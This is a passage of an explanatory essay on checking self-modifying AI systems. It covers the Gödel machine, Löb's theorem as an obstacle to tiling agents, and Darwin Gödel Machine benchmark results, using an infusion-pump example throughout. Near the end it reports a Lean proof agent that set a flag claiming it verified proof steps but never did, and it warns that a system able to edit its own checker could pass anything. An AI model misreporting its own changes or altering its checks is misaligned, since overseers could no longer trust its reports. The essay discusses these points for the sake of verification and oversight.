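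Spiwack soon lost track of how the proofs worked. People who maintain proofs by hand notice when one is badly organised because it is unpleasant to work with, so they improve it. Spiwack ended up with a proof file of more than 7,000 lines and did not know how to shorten it. The proof checker could still confirm the file was correct, so this affected the effort needed for the next change more than the safety of the program.

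### A machine that proves its own improvements

An AI could apply a similar rule to itself. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code but must first prove that the rewrite is worth making. It starts with a description, in formal logic, of its code, its hardware, what it knows about its surroundings, and a utility function that scores possible outcomes. It then searches for new code together with a proof that

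> expected utility of switching to the new code now > expected utility of continuing to search.

Continuing to search might lead to an even better rewrite later, so the proof has to take that into account as well.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody found a feasible way to build such a system until powerful language-model agents appeared, and the systems people then built relaxed the demand for proof. Even if proofs took less work to produce, the main difficulty would remain. Suppose a coding agent considers giving itself a new tool for running tests. The tool might help, but it could also confuse the language model inside the agent. Proving that the change would help would require a mathematical account of how the model will behave and which tasks it will get.

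The hospital's requirement is much easier to meet. A new version of the pump software has to keep the dose below the limit, but nobody has to prove that it is better than the old one.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Proof runs into a different problem when an AI has to approve a successor that will make its own decisions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied this case. Imagine an AI that acts only if it can prove, in a logical theory T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. It cannot list everything the successor will do, especially if the successor is cleverer. But it can show that the successor will take only actions that T proves safe. To conclude that those actions really are safe, it needs the following principle for every statement P about safety:

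> if T proves P, then P is true.

This looks harmless, since anyone who relies on T already assumes it. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove this principle for a particular P only if T also proves P itself. (T must include enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs.) Let P be "a dose of 1,000 ml an hour is safe", and suppose T proves the principle for P. Logicians know how to construct a sentence S that refers to itself:

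> S: if T proves S, then P.

The argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose T proves S. Then T also proves that it proves S, and combining this with S gives P. So if T proves S, then T proves P. T can prove this whole step.
2. By the principle, if T proves P, then P is true.
3. Together, steps 1 and 2 give "if T proves S, then P".
4. But that is S, so T has now proved S.
5. T can prove that it has proved S, and step 3 then gives P.

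So T proves that 1,000 ml an hour is safe. The same argument works for any other statement, including 0 = 1. A theory that contains the principle for every statement therefore proves everything, so its proofs of safety give no evidence that anything is safe.

The hospital can still accept a new version of the pump. The supplier's proof is about one particular program, and people at the hospital assume that Lean's theorems are true without needing Lean to prove that they are. The obstacle arises when an AI has to approve, in advance, every proof on which its successor will ever act.

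Several methods partly avoid this obstacle. The AI could use a stronger theory, consisting of T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, and then approve a successor that uses T alone. But that successor would have a weaker theory than its designer, and its own successor would need a weaker one still. An AI that started with ten such assumptions, each being that whatever the theory below it proves is true, could approve only ten generations this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical methods of avoiding the obstacle, but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

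Another approach is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. The paper sketches basic results of that kind for idealised agents that maximise expected utility, but these results fall far short of a guarantee about an actual AI.

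For a narrow requirement, the hospital can avoid the problem. If every dose request must pass through a verified cut-off that no successor can alter, the pump stays within its limit whatever theory the successor uses. Nobody has to trust the successor's proofs, because the cut-off only compares two numbers.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the idea of a system that rewrites itself but replaced the proofs with tests. They started with one simple coding agent, made of Python code and a language model. The agent could edit the code but not the model. Each round went as follows:

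1. The system picked an agent from an archive, favouring agents that had scored well and had few descendants.
2. That agent read the records of its own test results, proposed an improvement and added it to a copy of its code.
3. The new agent tried a set of programming tasks. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it had scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of faults in real Python projects, up from 20% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better editing tools and had started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

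Keeping weaker agents helped. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them. The system performed worse when it always built on its latest version.

Zhang and colleagues also put other language models into the original code and into the best rewritten code. The models are now old, but the results show how much depended on the part that the agent could not rewrite:

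| Language model | SWE-bench score with the original code | With the rewritten code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used during the rewriting | 20% | 50% |
| o3-mini | 23% | 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 59.5% |

A higher benchmark score is evidence only about the kind of task the benchmark tests. Zhang and colleagues warn that changes made to raise a score could introduce security holes, and that repeated rewriting could produce code that people can't follow. They ran the agents in a sandbox, kept a record of every change, and found no harmful behaviour.

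The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems that go further in the same direction. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants do, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people fixed the procedure for choosing and keeping agents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, a 2026 system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. If the hospital's supplier used a system like this, the system could not be allowed to change the specification or the proof checker, because it could then make any version pass.

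*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that modify themselves and write Lean proofs. A verifier checks only the proofs, so it cannot confirm an agent's description of how it has changed. One agent was supposed to start verifying the steps of its proofs separately. It set a flag indicating that it did this, but it never did, and it still solved more of the held-out problems than the other agents.

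### Explicit code or a trained network

Now suppose the supplier's AI designs two possible successors to the pump's dosing software. One is explicit code with a proof that it respects the dose limit, and the other is a trained network with good test results. The hospital would need different evidence for each:

| Question | Explicit code | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Does it stay below the dose limit? | The proof answers this | A proof about a separate cut-off answers this |
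| Does it do the same as the old version? | A proof of equivalence can answer this | Tests can compare the two on chosen patients |
| Does it choose good doses? | Trials | Trials |
| What will it do outside its specification? | Engineers can study the code | Tests and interpretability may give some idea |
| What does the next update need? | A new or repaired proof, and trials if the dosing rule changes | New trials |

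The hospital could accept explicit code on proof alone if the code is meant to behave exactly as before, for instance because the supplier has only made it faster. The old version must already have a good record with patients, and someone must confirm that the proof's assumptions still hold. If the code contains a new dosing rule, the proof still covers the limit, but the hospital needs trials to test whether the doses are good.

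A proof alone would normally justify accepting only the limits that the surrounding code enforces on the network. A verifier might prove a little more if the network is small. Retraining can change every weight, so the hospital would have to repeat the trials and any proof about the network itself.

Many successors will probably combine explicit code with a learned part. Suppose the right dose in millilitres per hour is 0.08 times a measure of kidney function, k. A small network produces an estimate e of k from the patient's records, and ordinary code calculates the dose and caps it at 10. The proof can treat the network as a box that might return any number:

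> for every number e, min(0.08e, 10) ≤ 10.

This holds no matter how bad the network is. But a network can also return a special value called "not a number" when a calculation goes wrong. Checking whether that value is greater than 10 always gives false, so code that caps the dose only "if dose > 10" would let it through. The proof has to cover this value as well as ordinary numbers.

A theorem about the right dose needs an assumption about the network:

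> if e is within 10% of k, the dose before the cap is within 10% of 0.08k.

For a patient with k = 50, the right dose is 4 ml an hour. An estimate between 45 and 55 gives a dose between 3.6 and 4.4. The theorem does not prove the estimate is that accurate, so the hospital has to test it.

If the supplier retrains the network, both theorems remain true and the proof checker still accepts their proofs. But the new network might estimate 125 for this patient, and the pump would deliver 10 ml an hour, two and a half times the right dose. The supplier could still truthfully tell the hospital that the proofs were valid. The hospital should therefore record which network it tested and repeat the tests whenever the supplier replaces it.

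The larger the learned part, the less the proof covers. If the code only passes the patient's records to a large network and caps the answer, the hospital should judge the successor as a trained network, however much verified code surrounds it.
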